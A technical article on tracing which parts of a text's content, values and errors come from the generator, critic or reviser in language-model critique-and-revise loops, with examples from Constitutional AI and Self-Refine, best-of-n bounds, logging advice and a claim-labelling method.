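# Attributing Content, Values and Errors to Generator and Critic in Critique-and-Revise Loops

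## How critique-and-revise loops work and why their authorship is unclear

In a critique-and-revise loop, one language model call drafts a text, another criticises the draft, and the text is then rewritten in response to the criticism. Developers use such loops to improve answers, code and mathematical proofs, and to produce training examples for new models. The final text is often better than the draft, but it is harder to attribute, because the rewriting call can add claims, judgements and mistakes that were not in the draft, and the final text does not show which sentences contain them.

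### One round of the loop

The generator writes the draft, the critic judges it, and the reviser writes the new version. For a task x (a question, say, or a passage to summarise) one round runs:

- y0 ~ G(x), the draft
- c ~ C(x, y0), the critique
- y1 ~ R(x, y0, c), the revision

The sign ~ means that the text on the left is one sample from the call on the right, so repeating the call may produce different text. In a second round, y1 replaces y0. Some developers use direct revision, y1 ~ R(x, y0), which skips the critique and asks for a rewrite immediately. The letters G, C and R stand for calls, and one model can handle all three with different prompts.

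A small example in *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) shows how quickly it becomes unclear who deserves credit. The task is to summarise the plot of a story, and a person wrote the critique.

| | Draft | Critique | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Michael is | in the waiting room | no comment | in the waiting room |
| Who betrayed him | his father Bill | Bill wasn't Michael's father | his friend Bill |
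| What he is thinking about | his family | no comment | his marriage |

The revision keeps the waiting room from the draft. It changes Bill's relation to Michael as the critique requested, but the critique only ruled out "father"; the reviser supplied "friend", perhaps from the story. The revision also adds a marriage that the critique didn't ask for. This may well be right, since the story opens with a mention of vows, but someone who checked only whether the revision had dealt with the critique would never notice it. "Friend" and "marriage" are both novel material, meaning content in the revision that was not in the draft, but only "friend" responds to the critique.

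### One model in every role

The method took its usual form in two works. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used the loop to make training data. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used it to improve answers on the spot, with no training. (Neither came from nowhere: Bai and colleagues describe some earlier experiments with self-critique and written feedback as very similar to theirs.)

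Self-Refine needs one model and three prompts, each with worked examples of the task. Under the first prompt the model writes y0. Under the second it reads the task and the draft and writes feedback, and the examples steer it towards feedback that points to particular phrases and proposes a concrete change. Under the third it rewrites. The rewriting prompt holds the whole history, not just the latest draft and critique:

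y(t+1) = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y0 ‖ c0 ‖ … ‖ yt ‖ ct)

Here M is the model, p_refine the human-written prompt, t the round number, and ‖ joins texts end to end. The loop stops after a set number of rounds, at most four in the experiments, or when the feedback contains a stop signal such as a high enough score. Across seven tasks, Madaan and colleagues report an average gain of about 20 percentage points over a single draft, but almost none in mathematics, where ChatGPT gave the feedback "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The long history complicates attribution because a phrase that the reviser cut in the first round is still in its prompt in the third and can come back.

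In two of the paper's examples, the new content in the revision comes from different steps of the loop. In the first, it comes from the reviser. A user mentions an interest in table tennis, and the draft reply calls it a great way to socialise and stay active. The critic points out that the reply contains no information about table tennis, so the reviser adds that the sport takes quick reflexes and good hand-eye coordination. In the second, the new content comes from the critic. The draft is a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to N in a loop, the critic gives the formula n(n+1)/2, and the reviser puts it into code. It is true that the model wrote both revisions, but that doesn't help a developer work out which of the three prompts to repair.

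Constitutional AI applies the loop to harmful requests in its supervised stage. It is named after its constitution, a written list of principles that the model is told to apply.

1. The researchers take a model trained only to be helpful and show it a prompt designed to draw out a harmful reply. Asked for help with hacking a neighbour's wifi, for instance, the model recommends an app.
2. They draw one of 16 principles at random. Each principle consists of a critique request and a revision request. They add the critique request to the conversation, and the model criticises its own reply.
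3. They add the revision request, and the model rewrites the reply.
4. They put the revision where the first reply stood, draw another principle and repeat, for four critiques and four revisions per prompt.
5. They join the original prompt to the revisions, leave the critiques out, and fine-tune a pretrained model on the result. The revisions from every round go in, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that the new model stays useful.

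Bai and colleagues ran this on 182,831 harmful prompts, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a model. They also tried revising without a critique first, which for large models scored about as well on harmlessness. The model sometimes wrote a critique when asked for a revision, or the reverse, until the researchers added worked examples of both. A label in the logs of such a loop therefore records the role the developer asked for, which may not match what the model wrote.

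One of their printed samples starts with a question about how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The draft gives advice. The critique objects to practical help with a crime and adds that petty theft can hurt lower-income communities. The first revision refuses, then suggests assistance programmes or food banks for anyone who has trouble affording groceries, which neither the draft nor the critique had proposed. That suggestion is part of the draft from the second round on. The second critique praises it, and it stays in every later revision. A reader who compared only the third and fourth revisions would see that the fourth inherited the suggestion, but not that the first revision introduced it.

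### Critics that advise and critics that rewrite

By 2026, the loop was common engineering practice. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) lists generate, critique, revise as a standard pattern. The feedback may come from the same model under another prompt, a different model, or a tool such as a test suite. The paper puts the usual number of passes in production at one or two. According to *Turing Agent* (2026), mathematical agents increasingly organise their work around repeated proof generation, critique and revision.

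In many of these systems, the critic is separate from the generator and can only advise it. Akyürek and colleagues trained a small critic to comment on the output of GPT-3, a model more than 200 times its size, which they left unchanged. GPT-3 wrote both the draft and the revision. The critic learned first from example critiques and then by reinforcement learning. For summaries and action plans, its reward was the overlap in wording between GPT-3's revision and a reference text, which does not directly measure whether the critique is true. This training favours any comments that move the revision closer to the reference, so the critic can strongly influence a text that contains none of its words.

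A 2026 engineering post by Anthropic describes an advising critic for web design. The critic opens the live page in a browser, scores it against four criteria and writes a detailed critique. The generator then either refines its design or starts afresh, and the loop runs for 5 to 15 rounds. In one run, on a site for a fictional Dutch art museum, the generator discarded nine rounds of work and rebuilt the site as a three-dimensional gallery in the tenth. When the same approach builds whole applications, a planner call first expands the user's request into a specification, and in one case it turned a single sentence into a specification with 16 features. So a model can write most of even the task x that reaches the generator.

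Rethlas, an agent for research mathematics, separates its critic from its generator more strictly. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a loop in which the generator writes a candidate proof as a file of lemmas. A verifier that receives only this file and the references then reports critical errors and gaps, and gives repair hints. The loop runs until no errors or gaps remain. A repair hint can contain the idea that makes the proof work, even though the proof is still in the generator's words.

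When a critic rewrites the answer directly, the critique may never exist as a separate text. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, gave a second model the question and the first model's answer and asked it to review and improve the answer. In the notation above, this combines C and R into one call, and the clearest trace of the critique is the difference between y0 and y1. That difference is hard to interpret because, as Ning and colleagues point out, a stronger second model may have solved the problem again from scratch, so a better final answer does not by itself show that the draft contributed anything.

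Some systems give the rewriting to a third component. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) presents Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent with a Generator, a Verifier and a Reviser. A flowchart from Google DeepMind (2026) shows that solutions the Verifier finds correct go straight to the output, while those that need minor fixes pass through the Reviser. The Reviser may therefore have changed one of Aletheia's proofs but not another. Each of the three roles also coordinates several calls to a Gemini model.

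### Why choosing among drafts is simpler

Best-of-n selection also pairs a generator with a critic. The generator writes n complete drafts and the critic picks one. The critic's preferences can strongly affect which draft is chosen, but the generator wrote every sentence of it, and the output can be no better than the best draft. Constitutional AI also uses this arrangement in its second stage, reinforcement learning, where a model judges which of two finished replies better fits a principle but writes neither of them at that step.

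A call that may write new text has no such limit. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) compared selection with synthesis, in which a model reads several attempts and composes a new answer. On only about 1% of questions, the new answer was correct even though every attempt was wrong. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) cites findings that synthesised answers often amount to a copy of one of the inputs. This makes attribution difficult, because a log that records only the roles looks the same whether the answer is new or copied.

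### What "who authored this?" can mean

Someone who asks who authored a passage may want to know who wrote the words, whose contribution changed the result, or who should be held responsible for it. In single-author writing, the same person is usually the answer to all three questions, but in a critique-and-revise loop the questions have different answers.

In the literal sense, the reviser wrote every word of y1, including the ones it copied, so it is more useful to ask where each piece of content first appeared. In the summary of Michael's story, the waiting room first appeared in the draft and the marriage in the revision.

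A contribution made a difference if the result would have been different without it. Without the critique, the revision would probably still have described Bill as Michael's father, so the critique led to the word "friend" even though it doesn't contain that word. Conversely, a generator's correct answer can survive word for word into the revision and still have made no difference, if a strong reviser would have given the same answer from the question alone.

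Responsibility does not automatically follow from either of these. Feng and colleagues report that Aletheia produced all the mathematical content of one research paper, but humans wrote the final version of every paper they describe. Their main reason was that authors are accountable for everything in a paper, including whether it credits earlier work properly, and that only humans can bear this accountability. A full log of Aletheia's calls would show where each lemma came from, but they could not have used it to decide whom to name as an author.

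### The person who wrote the instructions

The notation so far leaves out a fourth contributor, the person who wrote the prompts or the constitution. In the grocery-store sample, the fourth critique is that frank talk of illegality may be too intense for young children. Nothing in the user's question suggests that a child is involved, but one of the 16 principles has the critic check whether a reply is inappropriate for young children, and it was almost certainly the one drawn in this round. The fourth revision drops the statement that theft is illegal. The critic called for the cut and the reviser made it, but the reason for it goes back to a principle that a researcher wrote and to the random draw that selected it. Bai and colleagues say they chose the set of principles in a fairly ad hoc way.

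Instructions can shape a text before any critique exists. In Anthropic's web-design loop, the generator and the critic were given the same criteria, and phrases such as "the best designs are museum quality" pushed the pages towards a particular look. Even in the first round, before the critic had commented, the pages were noticeably better than an unprompted baseline. A design can therefore meet the critic's standards without the critic having influenced it.

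## What final texts and logs can show, and what to record

A loop's final texts alone cannot show how much of their content came from the generator, however many are collected. Logs of the drafts and critiques rule out many explanations, but only an experiment can show what the reviser would have written without the draft.

### Why final texts do not fix the split

Take one task x. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the generator writes the text y as its draft. Let r(y|x, d) be the probability that the loop returns y once the generator has written draft d, so that r covers the critique and the rewriting together. The loop then returns y with probability

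q(y|x) = Σ_d p(d|x) · r(y|x, d)

where the sum runs over every possible draft. An observer who reads enough final texts learns q, but not p or r. And whatever q turns out to be, at least two very different loops produce it:

- The generator already has p = q, and the reviser returns every draft unchanged. Here r(y|x, d) is 1 when d = y and 0 otherwise, so the sum reduces to p(y|x), which equals q(y|x).
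- The generator has any p at all, and the reviser ignores the draft and samples from q. Here r(y|x, d) = q(y|x) for every d, and since the probabilities of the drafts add up to 1, the sum is again q(y|x).

The generator supplies all the content in the first loop and none of it in the second. Reading more final texts won't help tell the loops apart, because both produce exactly the same distribution of final texts.

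Suppose, for example, that a loop answers a yes-or-no question with "yes" 60% of the time. All of these loops fit:

| Loop | Drafts that say yes | What the reviser does | Final texts that say yes | Runs where draft and final text agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 60% | returns the draft | 60% | 100% |
| Ignoring, different generator | 0% | answers yes 60% of the time | 60% | 40% |
| Ignoring, same generator | 60% | answers yes 60% of the time | 60% | 52% |
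| Reversing | 40% | turns yes into no and no into yes | 60% | 0% |

In the reversing loop, the generator leans towards no and the final texts lean towards yes, so final texts can suggest the opposite of the generator's opinion. Testing the generator separately isn't enough either, because the copying loop and the ignoring loop with the same generator have the same drafts overall and the same final texts overall. They differ only in which draft was paired with which final text, as the last column shows.

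Style helps with attribution only if the observer already knows how each call writes. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, joined the outputs of four to six agents into one text, removed the names and boundaries, and asked two language models to identify which agent wrote each stretch. With four agents, the models assigned about 30% of the tokens (words or parts of words) correctly, when random guessing would get 25%. A statistical method that compared each stretch with a prototype of each agent reached 73% to 77%. Their own method did best, at 82% to 87%. In it, each agent slightly biases its choice of words according to a secret key, and an auditor who holds the keys looks for the biases. But someone has to set this up before the agents write anything, and Nian and colleagues concede that heavier rewriting gradually erases the signal, which is a serious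 limitation for a loop whose purpose is rewriting.

### What selection guarantees

If the critic can only choose among n finished drafts, the final texts do constrain the generator:

q(y|x) ≤ n · p(y|x)

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves this by comparing the critic with a random draw. Picking one of the n drafts at random returns y with probability p(y|x), the same as generating a single draft. If y is among the drafts, the random draw picks it with probability at least 1/n, and the critic picks it with probability at most 1. The critic can therefore make y at most n times more likely, whatever its preferences.

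If a best-of-8 system returns a text 30% of the time, the generator must produce it in at least 0.30 / 8 = 3.75% of drafts. The bound also works for a set of texts, such as all those that contain a particular claim, which is more useful because long texts rarely recur word for word. If the 30% is an estimate from 30 texts out of 100, the true rate could plausibly be 21%, which would lower the minimum to about 2.6%.

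A slightly better minimum is available. The system can't return y unless y is among the eight drafts, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^8. Setting this to at least 0.30 gives p ≥ 1 − 0.7^(1/8), or about 4.4%. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact formula for a critic that scores every text differently:

q(y|x) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

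F(y) is the probability that a draft scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores lower. Proposing y in 4.4% of drafts is enough only if no draft scores higher than y. If 10% of drafts score higher, F(y) is 0.9, and the generator has to propose y in about 12.5% of drafts to reach the same 30%.

The critic can still have a large influence. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, the generator gives two answers equally often and the critic ranks one higher. With eight drafts, the system returns the higher-ranked answer 1 − 1/2^8 = 99.6% of the time.

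A reviser that can write new text breaks the bound completely. It can return y every time even if the generator never proposes it, so the ratio q/p has no upper limit. To get a minimum back, one has to assume something about the reviser. Suppose it turns a draft other than y into y at most a fraction ε of the time. Then q ≤ p + ε(1 − p), which rearranges to

p ≥ (q − ε) / (1 − ε)

If q is 30% and ε is 5%, the generator must propose y at least 26% of the time. If ε is 30%, the minimum is zero. But the final texts don't show what ε is, because ε describes how the reviser treats drafts.

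### The same problem in inferring what people want

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a similar result about people. They describe a person as a reward function, which encodes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour. They show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. To prove this, they use a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is. They assume the observer already knows how the person would act in every situation, so more observations would not help.

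The draft corresponds to the reward function and the reviser to the planner, so a reviser that ignores the draft is like a planner that ignores the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe the opposite extreme, in which the reward function gives 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest reward. This corresponds to the copying loop, in which the second step adds nothing to its input. They can also flip the sign of both the reward function and the planner without changing the behaviour, much as in the reversing loop.

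Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because their extreme explanations are about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour could be. The same holds for loops. "The reviser returns the draft" and "the reviser ignores the draft" are both very short descriptions, but the first gives all the credit to the generator and the second gives it none. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a person's wants would be more complicated than the extreme ones, but this claim is less secure, and most of their support for it is qualitative. One could similarly describe the history of the universe as an empty start plus a law that lists every event, and few physicists would give up on simplicity for that reason. Neither the theorem nor the argument about loops depends on the conjecture.

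The analogy does not extend to what an investigator can do next. The operator of a loop can save a draft and give the same reviser a different one, whereas nobody can read a reward function out of a person's head, or install a different one and watch what the same planner does with it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which wants are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that observation can't supply these beliefs. An operator can test how a reviser treats drafts, and needs such assumptions only when asking what a call values, as opposed to what it wrote.

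### What logged drafts and critiques add

With a log that pairs each draft with its final text, you can tell apart all four loops in the table above. A reviser whose final text agrees with the draft in every run isn't ignoring the draft, but one whose final text agrees in 52% of runs may well be.

The operator can learn more from repeated runs of one task. The generator's draft varies partly by chance, so the runs amount to a small randomised experiment. If the final answer is yes after 90% of yes drafts and 20% of no drafts, with the task and all the prompts unchanged, then the draft is causing the difference. Logs from many different tasks are weaker evidence of this, because an easy question tends to produce a good draft and a good revision whether or not the reviser used the draft.

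Most logs contain one run per task, so a reader has to judge from a single transcript. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that reading a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. They want anyone who makes a causal claim to restore the system to its state just before the step in question, change only the part of the history the claim is about, and run it again. They would also accept an estimate from a method that someone has checked against such runs. This is a position paper and its standard is demanding, but its central point applies directly to critique-and-revise loops. When a critique asks for a source and the revision includes one, the reviser might have added it anyway.

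Even a very large log covers only the drafts that the generator wrote. Suppose the generator answers yes in every run, and so does the final text. The reviser may be copying the draft, or it may answer yes whatever the draft says. Both explanations fit the log, because they differ only in what the reviser would do with a "no" draft or no draft at all, and the log contains neither case. This is why Ning and colleagues ran their reviser on null drafts, placeholders with the format of a real draft but none of its content. Likewise, if the reviser always received a critique, the log doesn't show what it does without one.

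Logs that record each call's output but not its input are even weaker evidence. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) examined the 184 failures in Who&When, a benchmark for tracing failures in multi-agent systems. The benchmark's logs omit the agents' inputs, and in at least 21% of cases developers could not reliably locate the fault from the outputs alone. In the grocery-store example from Constitutional AI, only the principle in the critic's prompt explains why the critique mentions young children.

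### When one model plays every role

In a loop like the one Madaan and colleagues built, the generator, critic and reviser are one model under three prompts. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves that when all the agents in a workflow share a model, a single conversation with that model produces the same transcripts with the same probabilities, as long as the system prompt changes at each step and the context, tool results and sampling settings stay the same. Even a complete transcript therefore can't show that a separate critic existed. Credit has to go to individual calls, each consisting of a model, a prompt and the text the model was given. "The critic caught the error" then means that the call with the critic's prompt produced text identifying the error.

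The generator and critic roles still matter when the same model fills both, because it behaves differently depending on how a text reaches it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often miss mistakes in their own output that they correct when the same mistakes appear to come from outside. The average rate of this blind spot was 64.5%.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested how much of this comes from the label on the text. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and told the model to check its work. In other runs they added an exact copy of the claim as a user message, a tool result or an entry in the model's memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, at least one of these labels made the model explicitly reject the claim significantly more often, with significant gains ranging from 23 to 93 percentage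 points. On arithmetic, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the claim in its own reasoning, but rejected it in 87% of cases when it appeared as a memory entry.

Each result rests on only 30 cases, and the relabelled versions also repeat the claim, so the label isn't the only change. When Chen and colleagues separated the two effects on one model, setting the claim apart from the surrounding text accounted for some of the gain and the role label for the rest. The models also often reached the right final answer without mentioning the mistake, so the experiment is good evidence about when a model will flag an error but much weaker evidence about whether the final text improves. Still, if a critic finds a mistake that the generator left in, the reason may be that the critic's prompt presented the draft as someone else's work. A developer who credits the critic and then moves its instruction into the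 generator's prompt may lose the benefit.

Using one model in every role also makes it hard to attribute a tendency to a single role. If the model tends to recommend seeing a doctor, the recommendation can enter through the draft, the critique or the revision. If it is removed from one call, the next call may add it. The log shows which call wrote the recommendation first, but all the calls share the model's tendency to make it.

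### Matching the evidence to the question

Replays and model swaps are experiments that can show more than logs alone. In a replay, the operator changes one thing and reruns the loop from a chosen step. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), for example, resamples a single step and measures how the outcomes change. A model swap is a replay in which a different model handles one call with the same prompt.

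| About | Question | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Does the sentence appear? | final text |
| Wording | Which call wrote it first? | full log |
| Wording | Would it have appeared without the draft? | replay |
| Quality | Is the final text good? | final text |
| Quality | Is it better than the draft? | full log |
| Quality | Did the content of the draft help? | replay with a null draft |
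| Error | Is there a mistake? | final text |
| Error | Was it inherited or introduced? | full log |
| Error | Which step caused it? | replay |
| Value | Does the text make this judgement? | final text |
| Value | Which call made it first? | full log |
| Value | Does it depend on the instructions? | replay with the instructions changed |
| Value | Does it depend on which model the call uses? | model swap |

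Best-of-n is the only exception to the first two levels, because a collection of final texts and the value of n are enough to show that the generator proposed a given text and roughly how often.

### What to record

A replay needs more than the texts, and an operator usually can't recover the missing pieces later. For each run, the log should hold:

- **Every version of the text.** This means each draft, critique and revision in order, including drafts that the critic rejected and versions that the generator abandoned.
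- **The complete input to every call.** The prompt, the earlier versions that the call could read, any tool results, and the labels that mark a text as the model's own or as someone else's.
- **The principle sampled in each round**, where the loop draws from a constitution, along with the list it came from. Otherwise someone has to guess the principle from the critique.
- **The exact model version behind each call.** A product name is not enough if the provider updates the model under the same name.
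- **The sampling settings.** Temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, any other limits on sampling, the random seed, and n if there was a selection step.
- **The path through the loop.** Which checks the text passed, whether it went to a reviser at all, and why the loop stopped.

The random seed may not be enough to repeat a run exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 intermediate states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, with a fixed script in place of a model. They restored each state several times from the same seed. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the original run's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once they restored that position too,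 every copy matched the original. The final grades were the same throughout, so comparing grades alone would not have revealed the problem.

An operator using a model hosted on a company's servers may be unable to repeat a run exactly. The practical alternative is to run the original and changed versions many times each and compare how often each result appears. The unchanged runs matter as much as the changed ones because they show how much the loop's results vary without any change.

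## Tracing passages and claims to the draft, the critique or the reviser

An operator who saved the draft, the critique and the revision can trace each claim in the final text to its source. Someone who has only the final text must guess the sources from its style, and most methods for doing this fail on rewritten text.

With all three texts, the work has four steps:

1. Split each text into single claims.
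2. Look for each claim of the final text in the draft, first by wording and then by meaning.
3. Look in the critique for the claims that have no match in the draft.
4. Go through the draft again and list the claims that did not survive.

Each claim in the final text then gets one of four labels:

| Label | Rule |
|---|---|
| Kept | The draft makes the same claim in the same words, or nearly |
| Reworded | The draft makes the same claim in different words |
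| Requested | The draft doesn't make the claim, but the critique states it or asks for it |
| Added unasked | The draft doesn't make the claim, and nothing in the critique calls for it |

### Splitting the texts into claims

One sentence often holds several claims. In the story summary discussed earlier, Michael is betrayed by his father Bill in the draft and by his friend Bill in the revision. Comparing whole sentences shows only that the sentence changed, while comparing claims shows that the reviser kept one (Bill betrayed Michael) and that another is new (Bill is his friend).

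There is no standard rule for where one claim ends and the next begins, so Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) counted whole sentences in *Attributed Text Generation via Post-hoc Research and Revision*. Their system, RARR, searches the web for evidence about a model's answer and edits the answer to agree with what it finds. Another way to split a text is by the questions it answers. Before searching, RARR has a model write questions about everything the passage asserts, such as when a television series premiered. It does this three times and pools the questions to miss fewer assertions. An operator could put one such list of questions to both the draft and the revision and see where the answers differ.

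Any reasonable rule will do, but the operator should fix it before labelling anything, because finer splitting can change the result considerably.

### Matching by wording, then by meaning

In *MixDetect*, Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) label each word of an edited text as kept, substituted or inserted. They first find the words that are identical in the original and the edited text, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and use unbroken runs of them as fixed points. Between the fixed points, they pair the remaining words by their similarity in context, without letting any pairs cross.

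The same sequence of steps works for claims, with two changes. First, the matching must allow claims to change position, because revisers move paragraphs around. Second, it is safer to check whether each claim implies the other than whether their meanings are similar, since "Bill is his father" and "Bill is not his father" share a topic and almost all their words. RARR has a check of this kind, in which a model writes down the answer that the passage implies and the answer that the evidence implies before judging whether they agree.

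Sometimes one version of a claim implies the other, but not the reverse. If "the drug may help" in the draft becomes "the drug helps" in the revision, the revision has added certainty. The stronger claim should count as new and the weaker one as deleted.

The "requested" label covers two situations, and the log should record which one applies. The critic may supply the content, like the formula in the programming example from Self-Refine, or only ask for it, like the facts about table tennis. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on peer reviews written with AI help, has a separate "hybrid" label alongside those for human and AI insights. It also labels each sentence separately, because a model told only to polish or expand a reviewer's points may add some of its own. For the same reason, a prompt telling the reviser to fix only what the critic raised is not evidence that the reviser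 did so.

If the loop ran for several rounds, each claim needs checking against every earlier version, since it may have carried over from one of them. Some tools record where text comes from as it is written. Reactant, an authoring tool presented in *Who Asked for This?* (2026), links changes to the requests that prompted them and marks any text that can't be traced to a recorded request. An author can select a passage and follow it back through its earlier wordings.

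### A worked example

In an invented example, a user asks a critique-and-revise loop whether to get a dog. The draft contains eight claims in 120 words. The critic recommends adding the yearly cost and a reminder to check the rental contract, and objects to a claim that small dogs need no exercise. The final text contains ten claims in 200 words.

| Label | Example | Claims | Share of claims | Words | Share of words |
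|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | dogs need company | 5 | 50% | 60 | 30% |
| Reworded | "puppies chew" becomes a warning about damaged furniture | 1 | 10% | 20 | 10% |
| Requested | the yearly cost of food and vets | 2 | 20% | 50 | 25% |
| Added unasked | a shelter is a better choice than a breeder | 2 | 20% | 70 | 35% |

The draft supplied 60% of the claims in the final text but at most 40% of the words, counting all 20 words of the reworded claim as the draft's. The unrequested additions make up a fifth of the claims but over a third of the words, because the reviser argued for them at length.

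The table leaves out what the reviser removed. Two of the draft's eight claims disappeared. One was the claim about small dogs, which the critic had objected to. The other was that some breeds cope well with being alone during the day, and nobody had asked the reviser to cut it. Without it, "dogs need company" is a much stronger warning to someone who works full time, although the sentence hasn't changed and its label is "kept". Deletions therefore need their own list, with each one marked as requested or unrequested. Bao and colleagues don't label deletions, since a deleted word has no position in the edited text. That makes sense for a detector that reads only the edited text, but an operator who has the draft can label them.

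### Counting words or counting claims

Claim counts depend on how finely a labeller splits the text. Each unasked claim in the example is 35 words long, and a second labeller might reasonably split each into two. Four of 12 claims would then be unasked, which would raise the unasked share from 20% to 33% and lower the draft's share from 60% to 50% without changing the word counts.

Word counts have the opposite weakness, in that they barely register some large changes in content. Inserting "not" adds one word and reverses a claim, while a thorough paraphrase can replace most of the words and leave every claim intact. Bao and colleagues make word counts more informative by separating the scope of an edit, Q, from its intensity, M:

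S = Q × M

Q, the scope of an edit, is the proportion of words affected. M, its intensity, is the average size of the change to those words on a scale from 0 to 1. The overall amount of editing, S, is Q multiplied by M. An edit that changes 80% of the words by an average of 0.1 therefore has the same S, 0.08, as one that changes 10% of them by an average of 0.8, though the first is probably a light polish and the second probably a new passage. When Bao and colleagues compared nine of Grammarly's editing commands, requests for more detail or description changed the scope most, while paraphrasing had a relatively large effect on intensity. Neither number measures whether the claims are still the same.

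Claims are a better unit than words for questions about content, mistakes or opinions, and words are better for questions about copying or style. Reporting both is best when they give noticeably different shares, as they do here.

### RARR's measures of preservation

Gao and colleagues faced a related problem in 2022. (By "attribution" they mean support from sources, not authorship.) A system could get a perfect score for support by throwing the answer away and pasting in a web page, so they also needed to measure how much of the original each edit preserved. They used two measures and multiplied them:

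- Intent: 1 if human readers judge that the revision completely preserves the original's intent, and 0 otherwise.
- Text: max(1 − Lev(x, y) / length(x), 0), where x is the original, y is the revision, and Lev is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn x into y.

If an edit changes 30 characters of a 200-character passage, the text score is 0.85. If it also changes the intent, the combined score is zero. The text score is based on characters because different programs split text into words differently.

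On answers to factual questions, they compared RARR with EFEC, an earlier system for correcting factual errors, and with the research and revision steps of LaMDA, a dialogue model:

| System | Intent preserved | Text preserved | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARR | 90.0% | 89.6% | 83.1% |
| LaMDA | 26.0% | 39.6% | 20.8% |
| EFEC | 16.0% | 39.1% | 10.4% |

EFEC often shortened a whole passage to one sentence or dropped the later sentences. This tends to raise the support score, since one sentence is easier to support than several. Gao and colleagues also edited 30 passages themselves until they judged every sentence supported, and preserved 88% of the originals. The sample was small and they graded their own work, but the result suggests that much of the rewriting by the other two systems was unnecessary.

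The text score is less suitable for a loop that is meant to add material, because it penalises additions as much as deletions. In the dog example, the final text is 80 words longer than the draft, so the revision needs at least 80 words of insertions. If the words are of similar length throughout, the score is at most 1 − 80/120, or about 33%, even though 75% of the draft's claims survived. A reviser that kept the whole draft and doubled its length would score zero. Counting kept and added material separately avoids this problem.

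### Could the generator have proposed the claim?

When a claim first appears in the revision, an operator may want to know whether the generator would ever have made it. One way to find out is to calculate how likely the generator was to write the sentence, which means multiplying the probabilities it gives to each successive token:

p(s|x) = p(s₁|x) · p(s₂|x, s₁) · … · p(sₘ|x, s₁, …, sₘ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt plus any text before the sentence, and s₁ to sₘ are the sentence's tokens. The raw number is hard to interpret because the generator can word the same point in a huge number of ways. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.3, has a probability of about 3.5 in 100 billion, even if the generator makes the same point in half its drafts.

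It is more useful to compare the probabilities of alternative continuations, such as "shelter" and "breeder" after the opening "it is better to get a dog from a". This shows which word the generator is more likely to produce once the subject has come up, but not whether it would have brought the subject up. It also requires access to the token probabilities, which some providers don't offer.

Repeated sampling deals with both problems. The operator runs the generator many times on the same task, with the same prompt and settings, and counts the drafts that make the claim in any wording. If the claim never appears in n samples, its true rate p could still be above zero. The chance of missing it every time is (1 − p)^n, and setting this to 5% gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

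p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Samples, none with the claim | Upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

3/n is a good approximation of the limit for all but the smallest samples. The limit assumes that the operator recognises the claim whenever it appears. If the matching catches only 80% of occurrences, the limit after 100 samples with no match is about 3.7% instead of 3.0%. Even with a rate below 3%, the generator might still propose the claim in nearly 300 drafts if the loop answers the same question 10,000 times.

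Even if the generator could have written a passage, it may not have done so in a given run. Suppose that 40 of 100 sampled drafts recommend a shelter, but the draft in this run didn't, and the reviser added the recommendation. The reviser wrote it, even though the generator often would have. Conversely, if a claim appears in only 1% of samples but is in the logged draft, the generator wrote it. Samples can't override the log of a particular run, but the operator can use them to predict the effect of changing the loop. Dropping the reviser wouldn't eliminate the shelter recommendation, because about 40% of the drafts would still contain it.

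When a single model plays every role, a high rate is weak evidence about the roles because all the calls share the model's tendencies. A rate near zero is more informative, since it suggests that the critique, the draft or the reviser's prompt brought out something that the generator's prompt did not.

### When only the final text is left

Even without logs, a classifier trained on each model's style might recognise the generator's writing. *A Ship of Theseus* (Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of whether style survives rewriting. The title refers to the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank.

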